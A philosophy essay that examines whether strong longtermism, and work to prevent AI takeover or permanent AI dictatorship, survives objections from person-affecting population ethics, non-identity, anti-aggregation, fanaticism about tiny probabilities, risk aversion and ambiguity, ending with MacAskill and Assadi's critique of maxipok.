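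## Without total utilitarianism: population ethics and moral duty

The estimates for asteroids and pandemics count every person who never comes to exist as a life lost. Thorstad granted this for the sake of argument, but people with person-affecting views reject it. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on "controversial population axiologies".

They think AI safety work avoids this problem, because a world ruled by an AI or a dictator would probably still have a vast population, and the work would mostly affect how well those people live. Even if we don't believe that creating happy people is good, we can believe that if trillions of people are going to exist anyway, it would be better for them to be happy.

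### Three futures compared

Suppose the far future could go in three ways. In the good future, 100 trillion people each have a welfare of 80. In the AI-run future, a different 100 trillion people each have a welfare of 20. In the third, humanity dies out and nothing replaces it. The table compares the second and third futures with the good one, leaving aside effects on people alive today.

| View | Is extinction worse than the good future? | Is the AI-run future worse? |
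|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes | Yes |
| Average (the average welfare of everyone who ever lives) | Only if future people would be better off than past people | Yes |
| Wide person-affecting | No | Yes |
| Narrow person-affecting | No | No |
| Narrow, but miserable lives count against an outcome | No | Only if lives under AI are worse than nothing |

The narrow and wide person-affecting views differ over how to compare outcomes that contain different people. On the narrow view, we can't compare them, because nobody is better or worse off in one than in the other. On the wide view, we pair each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compare their welfare as if they were the same person. In the example, each of the 100 trillion pairs loses 60, as on the total view. Greaves and MacAskill therefore expect wide views to agree with total utilitarianism about AI. They reject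 narrow views as implausible because these views cannot rank futures with different people. Their argument is brief, but Parfit's example of the risky energy policy supports it, since on a narrow view nothing is wrong with a policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later.

On the average view, the result depends on the past. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 30. Extinction would leave the average at 30, and the good future would raise it to almost 80. The AI-run future would lower it to about 20, which makes that future worse than extinction. If people in the past had averaged 80, extinction would leave the average at 80.

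Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the average view comes much closer to the total view if a very large number of lives are beyond our influence. If there are *N* such lives with an average welfare of *b*, adding *n* lives with an average welfare of *w* changes the overall average by *n*(*w* − *b*)/(*N* + *n*). When *N* is far larger than *n*, this is about *n*(*w* − *b*)/*N*. Because *N* is the same whatever we do, the best option has the highest *n*(*w* − *b*). Like the total view, this adds up a value for each new life, but the value is the life's welfare minus *b*.

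Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population may be large enough for this, since it includes animals that have already lived. If those lives were worth about nothing on average, *b* is close to zero, and extinction is about as bad as on the total view. The argument is more plausible if 10¹⁴ people are still to come than if 10²⁴ are, because the background population has to be larger than the future one.

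The last row of the table reflects the asymmetry, the common belief that we ought not to create miserable people but have no duty to create happy ones. Greaves and MacAskill say in a note that person-affecting theories usually don't specify how to deal with risk, and they cite Thomas's work on several ways of extending them. The choice of extension affects how we compare extinction with survival. Suppose there is a 99% chance that future people will have a welfare of 80 and a 1% chance that they will have a welfare of −80. If we judge each possibility separately, the happy lives count for nothing and the miserable ones count against survival, so extinction would be better. If we judge each person's overall prospects, everyone has an expected welfare of 78.4, and survival is no worse than extinction. On either approach, we have strong reason to prevent an AI regime that would make people miserable.

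### If the future will probably be bad

Greaves and MacAskill also address people who think the future will contain more suffering than happiness. On that view, preventing extinction would do harm, but making a long-lasting civilisation less bad would still do good.

This works only if an AI takeover is likely enough to leave a civilisation behind. Suppose a pessimist expects future lives to have an average welfare of −5 without a takeover. A takeover either kills everyone and leaves nothing, which is worth 0, or leaves people living under a regime at −50. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a takeover has an expected value of −25 per life, so preventing it is good. If only one takeover in twenty leaves people living under the regime, the expected value is −2.5, and the pessimist should prefer the takeover. The break-even point is one in ten. A pessimist should therefore support work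 against permanent dictatorship much more readily than work against AI systems that would kill everyone.

### Would both futures have as many people?

Greaves and MacAskill's argument is robust only if the future population is "roughly fixed-size" whether or not there is a takeover. The individuals will almost certainly be different, which is why the narrow view gives no verdict. It is much less clear that the numbers would be similar. In Newberry's scenarios for the Milky Way, a civilisation of digital people has a billion times as many lives per century as a biological one. If AIs filled the galaxy with digital workers, while humans would have filled it with people like us, the two populations would be very different in size.

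The views then disagree. Suppose the good future again has 100 trillion people at 80, but the AI-run future has 10,000 trillion at 10. On the total view, the AI-run future is more than twelve times better. On a wide person-affecting view, it is worse, because each of the 100 trillion pairs loses 70 and the extra people count for nothing. If the AI kept only a trillion people, at 70 each, the future would lose 99% of its value on the total view. On the wide view, a trillion people would each lose 10, a total loss nearly 800 times smaller. So the AI argument depends on population ethics only if the two populations differ greatly in size.

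The argument also requires that the AI workers matter morally. Greaves and MacAskill count descendants of any kind, including non-biological ones, as long as their moral status is at least comparable to ours. They say the leading theories in philosophy of mind support the possibility of conscious computers. If those theories are wrong and computers cannot be conscious, a takeover that leaves only machines amounts to extinction, and a person-affecting view gives no reason to prevent it beyond the deaths of people alive at the time. The argument would still apply to a dictatorship over humans.

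"The Case for Strong Longtermism" puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, but that figure covers all outcomes as bad as extinction, so someone with a wide person-affecting view needs a separate estimate for futures in which people still exist. Suppose there is a 0.01% chance this century of a lasting AI regime that rules the 10¹⁴ people of the paper's restricted estimate and halves the value of their lives, and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such regimes. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving five lives, 200 times as much as spending it on bed nets. These inputs are guesses, like the paper's, but even if they overstate the benefit by a factor of 100, AI work would still do more good than nets. So there is still a case for AI work without the total view, but it is weaker and rests mostly on preventing permanent tyranny.

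### From better to obligatory

ASL is a claim about which options are best. Bostrom mostly avoided the question of duty by giving his advice to utilitarians, and he limited maxipok to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. Deontic strong longtermism (DSL) is meant to apply to everyone. It is the claim that, in the most important decisions today, we ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

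Greaves and MacAskill derive DSL from ASL with the stakes-sensitivity argument. It uses two ideas from non-consequentialist ethics, side-constraints and prerogatives. A side-constraint is a limit on what we may do to people even for a good end, such as the rule against torture. A prerogative is a permission to give our own interests extra weight.

- P1: When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraints apply and any prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
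- P2: The most important decisions today meet all of these conditions.
- C: So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

By ASL, every near-best option does most of its good in the far future, so DSL follows. The argument is valid, and P1 is close to the principle that Greaves and colleagues drew from the pond. P1 allows for some acts always being wrong and some sacrifices never being required. To show that stakes matter at all, Greaves and MacAskill point to Kant, who notoriously held that we must not lie even to save a friend's life, and to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives.

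P2 is most plausible for money that someone has already decided to give away. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, a donor with $10,000 can save the equivalent of 10,000 lives through AI safety or 2.5 lives through bed nets, and she gives up the same amount either way. Choosing a career may require a greater sacrifice, but they think it falls far short of being too much to demand. They don't try to settle the harder question of how much she or her country should give altogether, and say only that even if there is a limit to what morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it.

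P1 doesn't apply to an option that harms people today, such as closing hospitals to pay for pandemic research, if a serious side-constraint forbids the harm. Greaves and MacAskill add that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good without the harm. For example, even if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic, it could have done so without the Terror.

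### Mogensen and the Non-Identity Problem

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts the axiological thesis but doubts that any sound argument leads from it to a duty. He targets the 2019 version of the argument, which had the broader premise that when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison, so we ought simply to do what is best.

Mogensen's first counterexample comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers are watching. But with enough viewers, the total enjoyment lost plausibly outweighs his pain, and that total grows without limit as the audience grows. To show that letting Jones suffer could be the better outcome,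 Mogensen imagines a series of choices, each between helping some people and helping a much larger group with a slightly milder complaint. Helping the larger group is better in each choice, and the last group is the viewers.

P1 is narrower than the 2019 principle, but the Jones case is still a problem for it. Leaving Jones there breaks no constraint against harming people, since we didn't trap him, and the rescuer gives up nothing either way. P1 therefore seems to require us to let the match go on. Greaves and MacAskill could restrict P1 to cases where the benefit to each person is large. This would not weaken the AI argument, because each person would benefit greatly from not living under a permanent tyranny.

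Mogensen thinks the main difficulty is the Non-Identity Problem. In his example, Hiroko has an infection that will cause blindness in any child she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. He asks us to assume that blindness lowers welfare, or to substitute some condition that does. Most people think she ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better but doubts that it is obligatory.

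Mogensen compares two variations. If Hiroko's only options were a blind child and no child, she would be permitted to have the blind child. If her options were a sighted child and no child, she would be permitted to have none. It would then be surprising if it were wrong to choose the blind child over the sighted one. Mogensen says this doesn't prove his point, since permissions don't always combine in this way, but that anyone who disagrees owes an explanation. The explanation can't be that Hiroko would be worse off without a child, because we can suppose she would be equally happy either way. Nor can it be that waiting has a better outcome, because having a happy child is plausibly better than having none, and nobody thinks she must have one.

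Mogensen explains his verdict using Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that *justify* an act that would otherwise be wrong and reasons that *require* an act that would otherwise be optional. The chance to save a stranger's life at great risk to yourself justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. It doesn't require you to give up an afternoon of video games, though the promise does. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of someone we might create is a reason that only justifies. On this view, we may make sacrifices to create happy people, but we never have to, however many of them there would be.

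Greaves and MacAskill could reply that far more is at stake than in Hiroko's case. Mogensen answers that if she may choose the worse option once, she may do so repeatedly, until the total loss is as large as we like. This step is doubtful. I may spend this evening on myself rather than helping anyone, but it doesn't follow that I may spend every evening that way. Permission to do less than the best often ends as the losses add up, which is what P1 implies.

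### Does climate policy answer him?

Greaves and MacAskill reply to the non-identity objection with the example of climate change. Governments clearly ought to act on it. In Nicholas Stern's review of its economics, the great majority of the expected damage comes after 2100, when nearly all the victims will be people who are not yet alive. Any serious climate policy will also change who those people are. If we could never have duties based on how our choices affect people whose identities depend on those choices, the welfare of future people would give us no duty to prevent most of the damage.

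This is a strong objection to the view that such effects never create duties, but it is weaker support for DSL. We might have a duty not to leave our descendants a badly damaged world without having a duty to make their lives as good as possible. Mogensen could also say that limiting emissions is much better and that we have a strong reason to do it, as he does about Hiroko's choice.

A duty of this more limited kind is easiest to defend in the case of AI. Mogensen expects most efforts to raise average welfare in the far future to replace people who have good lives with different people who have even better ones, since later generations will probably be richer and healthier than we are. A duty to do that is the hardest to believe in. A permanent AI dictatorship might instead give people lives far worse than ours. Mogensen also considers a version of his view on which the prospect of a life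 not worth living does create a requirement to prevent it. On that version, we could be obliged to prevent a regime that would make trillions of people miserable, but not one in which their lives would be tolerable.

That version also avoids implying that we have a duty to let humanity die out. Such a duty would follow if happy lives could not offset terrible ones, because every large future will include some people who suffer terribly, for instance from genetic diseases. On Mogensen's view, the good lives justify allowing the bad ones, so we may continue the human race, though its future happiness doesn't oblige us to.

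### The complaints of future people

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) sets non-identity aside and assumes that future people have the same claims on us as people alive now. Curran objects to adding up those claims. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills all 100 million people in a country. It saves 50 lives in expectation, so it does more good than the treatment. But it reduces each person's risk of death by only one in two million, while each patient faces certain death without treatment.

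Many philosophers deny that a large number of weak claims can outweigh one strong one. Some never add claims together and instead compare the strongest claim on each side. Others accept partial aggregation, which counts weaker claims together only if they are strong enough to be relevant, so saving ten people from paralysis could take priority over saving one from death. On both approaches, Curran argues, Arthur must treat the patients. She concludes that longtermist projects are often impermissible when they compete with claims like the patients'.

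Arthur might object that we should consider the 50 people who would die, not everyone's tiny risk. Curran replies in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that if 100 million people had independent risks of disease, some would almost certainly die, and a treatment would save real victims. But in a catastrophe either everyone dies or nobody does, so there are no 50 victims whose claims could outweigh those of the ten. Each of the 100 million has a claim against death, but we must discount it to one two-millionth of its full strength.

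Greaves and MacAskill reply that the objection proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could do very little for any particular person, and the same is true of voting, joining an important protest or cutting one's carbon emissions. Yet in at least some of these cases the act is obligatory, and they think the best explanation is that so much is at stake. But as they admit in a note, nobody in these examples has to give up a chance to save many identified people. The examples show that tiny benefits can add up to a duty when they don't compete with anything weightier, but this doesn't answer Curran's objection, which concerns cases where they do.

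Mogensen and Curran's own examples offer a better reply. Mogensen says that nobody should accept a view that requires us to save one identified patient rather than vaccinate a whole population, even when the vaccine would save millions. Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. A government can either protect the city or pay to treat Donald, who will otherwise die. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but on her account Donald has the stronger claim. She agrees that this conclusion would be very hard to accept.

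One of her answers is that we should judge whole programmes rather than single projects. Natural disasters happen often enough that a programme to prevent them will almost certainly save someone. For instance, if the programme protected 10,000 such cities, the chance that at least one of the volcanoes would have erupted is over 99%. Extinction can happen only once, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it. Even halving a 5% risk of AI catastrophe would leave a 97.5% chance that the work saved nobody. The distinction is real, but it has the odd result that whether we may protect 10 million people from a volcano would depend on how many other volcanoes there are.

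How damaging Curran's objection is also depends on the amount of money spent. The forum post *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies the same kind of theory to charity, weighing the strength of the claims that each dollar addresses. But the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) distributes bed nets, which, like AI work, reduce many people's risk by a little. If a net costs $5 and protects two people, the $4,000 that saves one life protects 1,600 people and lowers each person's risk of death by one in 1,600. If the risk of AI catastrophe is 5%, and $1 billion prevents 1% of such catastrophes, that money lowers the risk of everyone alive by one in 2,000. The individual claims are then almost equally strong. Someone who allows similar claims to add up should prefer AI work, because $1 billion would give this benefit to eight billion people, compared with 400 million if it were spent on nets.

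With Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1% risk, each person's benefit from the AI work falls to one in 100,000, and the people who would receive nets have much stronger claims. The case for nets is also stronger if we count only actual victims, because nets will almost certainly save some children. For a donor with $10,000, the case for AI work is weaker still. Even with a 5% risk, her money reduces each person's chance of dying by one in 200 million, while a net benefits each person under it as much as before. This is one reason to agree with Schmidt and Barrett (2023), who argue in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

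### Caring less about distant people

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener grants the longtermist's claims about population ethics, small probabilities and our ability to predict, but denies that we should care as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries. His example is the United States deciding whether to help Ukraine or invest in AI safety. If only long-term effects matter, the 43 million Ukrainians are practically irrelevant to the decision.

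He argues that personal ties can't explain why this is wrong. We may owe more to relatives, friends and people who have helped us, but we still owe a lot to strangers. If we could help a quadrillion strangers alive today, doing so would outweigh almost anything else. So he looks for reasons to care less about distant people than about present strangers, and finds two.

Riedener concludes that we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now, but that we often ought to help people today even when longtermist projects would do more good in expectation. One of his reasons is authenticity. In his example, Leah teaches Zen meditation, but she has always found it tedious and doesn't believe the philosophy. Something is wrong with her life, because she acts for the sake of things she doesn't really value. Riedener thinks we would be in a similar position if we devoted ourselves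 to the far future. In a million years people may enjoy kinds of art, friendship and virtue that we can't imagine, and we can't genuinely appreciate a good when we have no idea what makes it good. His other reason is that helping people so remotely and indirectly adds much less meaning to our lives than helping our contemporaries.

Riedener's argument assumes that welfare consists at least partly in objective goods, such as friendship and achievement, rather than only in pleasure or satisfied desires. It is most convincing about goods we cannot imagine. We know what is bad about pain, fear and captivity, and we can care about preventing them without knowing what goods people will enjoy in a million years. An AI dictatorship might also begin within decades, and its first victims would be people much like us. His view therefore weakens the duty to bring about a magnificent future more than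 the duty to prevent a terrible one.

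## Tiny probabilities, risk aversion and uncertain odds

Someone can accept the total view and a duty to do as much good as possible, yet still refuse to gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹², or one million, lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Greaves and MacAskill agree that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand.

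In 2003 Bostrom could assume that we should maximise expected value. He was advising utilitarians, who usually accept this, and his case for safety over speed didn't depend on tiny chances. By 2013 he was multiplying 10⁵⁰ lives by a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Greaves and MacAskill had to defend maximising expected value because they claim that strong longtermism follows from a wide range of moral and decision-theoretic views. They also recommend passing up malaria nets, which almost certainly save lives, for projects that will probably make no difference.

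### The devil's trades

Beckstead had found no solution to this problem in his dissertation. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) develops it with a story about a dying woman. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with 99.9% probability, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on.

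| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but if she accepts all of them she will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

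- **Timidity:** we may sometimes refuse a trade that lowers the probability of a prize very slightly, however much larger the prize becomes.
- **Recklessness:** we should give up any certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough finite good.
- **Intransitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof has the same structure as the story. If we are never timid, we can always find a slightly less probable prize that is worth the trade, and we can repeat this until the probability is as small as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble must then be better than the certain good we started with. This is recklessness, which most other writers call fanaticism.

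Fanaticism is weaker than expected value, because it implies only that *some* prize is large enough. Suppose someone starts with a thousand certain lives and insists on a tenfold increase for every 0.1% fall in probability. She is a fanatic, but she would want about 10²⁷⁶²⁰ lives before accepting a one-in-a-trillion chance, so she would turn down the quintillion. Longtermists therefore need both a proof that we should be fanatics and some reason to think that the prizes on offer are large enough.

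### What it costs to be timid

Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to redesign the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 people, but one time in a hundred it would save only 999. Her next version would save 100,000, but one time in a hundred only 998. Each redesign seems clearly better than the last. After a thousand of them, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people 99 times in a hundred and nobody otherwise, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who is timid about such cases has to deny that the final design is better than the original.

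Timidity also makes our choices depend on things we can't affect. The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. If enough people in distant galaxies have already had wonderful lives, the universe may be close to that limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would then add almost no value.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) starts from a choice between saving one life and funding research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Thornley's summary presents the difficulties for the non-fanatic as a series of decisions in which she can avoid at most one of the unwelcome options. One decision resembles the devil's trades, with a prize that grows by a factor of ten billion each time. In another, she may have to rank two options one way while knowing she would reverse the ranking whatever she learned about, for instance, how well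 people lived in ancient India.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, objects that the general principles behind these arguments about distant places and ancient history are inconsistent with fanaticism. Restricting the principles to limited, well-behaved gambles can repair the arguments, but anyone who finds the general principles convincing has as much reason to reject fanaticism as to accept it.

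### The case for ignoring tiny chances

The best reason to ignore very small probabilities is that fanaticism has serious problems of its own. A gamble might offer a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, which is therefore infinite, so by expected value the gamble is better than saving any finite number of people. But the gamble always saves a finite number, so whatever the result, an expected value maximiser would rather cancel it and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that other fanatical theories face similar gambles, unless they reject the very plausible principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

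If an infinite good is possible, a fanatic should also prefer any chance of it to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but instead devote nearly all their resources to seeking a way to achieve infinite value, though they are almost certain that none exists. Seeking infinite value might not change much about what we do today, since helping humanity survive and flourish is plausibly the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. But our reasons would change, and we would want to prevent climate change mainly because future people might then discover a source of infinite value.

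Ignoring very improbable outcomes avoids both problems. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested doing so in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended similar views. The simple version fails because any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Ten more years of life, for example, could go in trillions of slightly different ways. Beckstead and Thomas construct a version in which we set aside the best and worst results of each option, up to some small probability at each end, and use them only to break ties. With a cut-off of one in a million, this version agrees closely with expected value about ordinary risks, and it implies that we should save the thousand people. However, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off is then no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

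Ignoring probabilities below one in a million would do less damage to longtermism than one might expect. It would remove the low estimate of 10¹⁸ future lives, which rests on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, but leave the main estimate of 10²⁴ largely intact for someone who gives that settlement a 0.1% chance.

Nor would it rule out small gifts to AI safety, because it applies to the probability of an outcome, not to the probability that a particular gift will change the outcome. If an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening, it is far too likely to ignore, and reducing its probability by one in ten billion counts in full. To dismiss the gift, we would have to ignore small chances of *making a difference*. But then 100,000 people with $10,000 each would all regard their own gifts as worthless, even if they thought the $1 billion programme their gifts would fund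 was worthwhile.

### How small are the chances?

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough to worry about. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. By their cautious estimate for AI, $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A $10,000 gift has a chance of one in ten billion. (They write "$10 billion" when making this comparison, but the figure follows from $1 billion.)

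The table shows how these chances depend on the size of the risk, assuming $1 billion always prevents 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | Chance that $10,000 averts it | $1 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,000 |
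| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If the risk is 5%, as in the surveys of AI researchers, a government that spends $1 billion is 500 times as likely to avert a catastrophe as a cyclist is to die on a 35-mile ride. An individual donor's chance of averting one is still only one in 200 million. The closest everyday comparison Greaves and MacAskill can find for the donor is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion. They doubt that this reduction is why people wear a seat belt on such a drive.

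The comparison with helmets is incomplete, because a helmet costs very little, while the same $1 billion would save about 250,000 lives if spent on nets. Even with a 5% risk, a government that spends it on AI safety instead has a 99.95% chance of averting no catastrophe. That is a much harder choice than wearing a helmet, though a 0.05% chance of success is still far higher than one in a trillion. The value of success may also depend on unlikely assumptions, as Tarsney found when he modelled how long our influence lasts. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that we should trust our intuitions about what societies should do and distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities.

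### Does risk aversion help?

Risk aversion, like ignoring small chances, is an alternative to maximizing expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, describes a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems reasonable to prefer the 49.

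Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows for this. We start with the value of the worst outcome, then add each further improvement multiplied by R(*x*), where *x* is the probability of doing at least that well. If R(*x*) = *x*, the result is the expected value. If R(*x*) = *x*¹·⁵, an even chance of 100 species is worth 100 × 0.5¹·⁵, or about 35.

Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion strengthens their case, because the projects they recommend prevent catastrophes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a future worth 100 and a 20% chance of one worth nothing. Raising the 80% to 81% adds 1 to the expected value. If we account for risk aversion by weighting the probability with R(*x*) = *x*¹·⁵, the same change raises the value from 71.6 to 72.9, a gain of about 1.3. A small benefit that people receive whichever future occurs is worth the same in both calculations, so risk aversion makes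 prevention about a third more valuable relative to that benefit.

### Pettigrew's argument for extinction

This assumes that extinction is the worst that can happen. Pettigrew points out that a long future might instead be full of misery. He considers four possible futures, with their value measured in years of extraordinarily happy life, and two charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to end humanity painlessly. The last two columns show how a donation to each charity changes the probabilities, in units of one in ten billion.

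| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if R(*x*) = *x*¹·⁵ | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | +3 | −2 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | About 99.85% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | 1.5 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

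In expected value, a donation to the Happy Future Fund gains 3 billion from the happy future and loses 1 billion from the miserable one, a net gain of 2 billion. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation loses about 2,000, since its effects on the happy and miserable futures cancel out.

Risk aversion reverses the ranking. A change in the chance of the worst future now counts 1.5 times as much as before, because *x*¹·⁵ changes 1.5 times as fast as *x* when *x* is close to 1. A change in the chance of the best future counts only 0.0015 times as much, because *x*¹·⁵ changes that much more slowly when *x* is one in a million. The Happy Future Fund's gain of 3 billion shrinks to 4.5 million and its loss grows to 1.5 billion, while the Quiet End Foundation now gains about 3 billion. Pettigrew states the result for exponents above 1.5, but on his figures the Quiet End Foundation is already the best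 choice at about 1.04. At that exponent the birdwatcher would value her gamble at 48.6 species, so she is barely risk-averse.

Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who are not risk-averse. He imagines a climber who must decide for a roped party of eight whether to attempt a dangerous ascent. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because when our choices could harm others, we should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious. He accepts that many readers will take the result as a reason to reject the whole approach. *The Monist* published a later version as *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024).

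Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that we don't need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all. They add that a version of the Non-Identity Problem undermines taking future people's attitudes into account. The climbers will exist whichever way their leader turns, but our choices affect which future people will exist, if any do.

Pettigrew's assumptions about the donations are also questionable. On his figures, giving to the Happy Future Fund produces a relative increase of 0.03% in the chance of a long happy future and 10% in the chance of a long miserable one. He argues that trying to secure a long happy future may make the future long without making it happy, and that research on AI or nuclear safety may show bad actors how to do harm. This is a reason to expect some increase in the chance of misery, but not a relative increase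 more than 300 times larger than the one for a happy future.

Suppose instead that the donation lowers the probability of extinction by the same amount and leaves the relative odds of the other futures unchanged. Nearly all the extra probability then goes to the mediocre future. With an exponent of 1.5, the donation is worth about 9,000, and raising the probability of extinction by the same amount does about as much harm. Preventing extinction would be bad only if the long miserable future had a probability above about one in a million, which is a thousand times Pettigrew's estimate. Under expected value, the threshold would be about two in a million. So the probability we assign to a terrible future matters much more than whether we are risk-averse.

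Risk aversion clearly supports work to prevent a permanent AI dictatorship that would make people miserable, because such work reduces the chance of the worst outcome. It weakens the case for bringing about a magnificent future. In a 2019 lecture, according to Pettigrew, Buchak used her theory to argue that averting extinction should take priority over improving people's health today, which should in turn take priority over improving the chances of a wonderful long-term future.

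### When the odds themselves are uncertain

All these theories need probabilities, and the ones for AI are largely guesses. Many people are ambiguity averse, meaning they prefer known odds to unknown ones. If one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds an unknown mixture, they would rather bet on the first, whichever colour they have to pick. A donor with this preference might choose bed nets over AI safety because trials have measured how well nets work. Greaves and MacAskill think the preference is irrational. They also think an altruist who has it should care about uncertainty in how the world will go, not in how much difference she makes. Estimates of near-term extinction risk already range from about 1% to 50%, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that funding prevention makes this uncertainty worse.

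Someone might instead have imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability estimates rather than a single one. On this view, one option is better than another only if it is better on every estimate in the set, so strong longtermism would not be clearly true if even one estimate put AI safety work below malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill give an example with 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% risk of AI catastrophe, and $1 billion that removes only 0.001% of that risk. AI work would then save 0.001 lives per $100, against 0.025 for the nets. They reply that no reasonable set contains this estimate, though they are more confident that it would be unreasonable as someone's single best guess. But a critic could use a less extreme estimate. AI work only matches the nets if each of the three inputs is about 16 times lower than in their restricted estimate, which means six trillion future lives,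 a 0.006% risk, and $1 billion that removes 1/1,600 of that risk. A critic could also include an estimate on which AI safety work slightly increases the risk, and Greaves and MacAskill would then have to show that no reasonable estimate allows this.

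## MacAskill and Assadi's case against maxipok

Thorstad, Mogensen and Curran all doubt that reducing existential risk is as valuable, or as obligatory, as longtermists claim. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi accept that the far future matters most, but argue against maxipok because they deny that avoiding existential catastrophe is the only way to improve that future. MacAskill is one of the two philosophers behind the academic case for strong longtermism. Beckstead made a similar objection to maxipok in 2013, and Bostrom replied that existential risk is a useful focus if likely futures are either very good or very bad. MacAskill and Assadi state that condition as a precise claim and ask whether there is good reason to believe it.

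### Two kinds of impact

Like Greaves and MacAskill, they compare each action with a baseline of wasting the money or time. Let *Px* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we take action *x*, and let *Kx* be the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. *Pb* and *Kb* are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the future has an expected value of *Px* × *Kx* with the action and *Pb* × *Kb* without it. Subtract the second from the first, then add and subtract *Px* × *Kb*, and the action's impact is

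(*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*).

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The part after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. The world's governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% worse at all times. If a future in which humanity survives without the world government is worth 100, the government's existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is a loss of 4, yet maxipok implies forming the government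 because it makes catastrophe less likely. On these figures, the government would be worth forming only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

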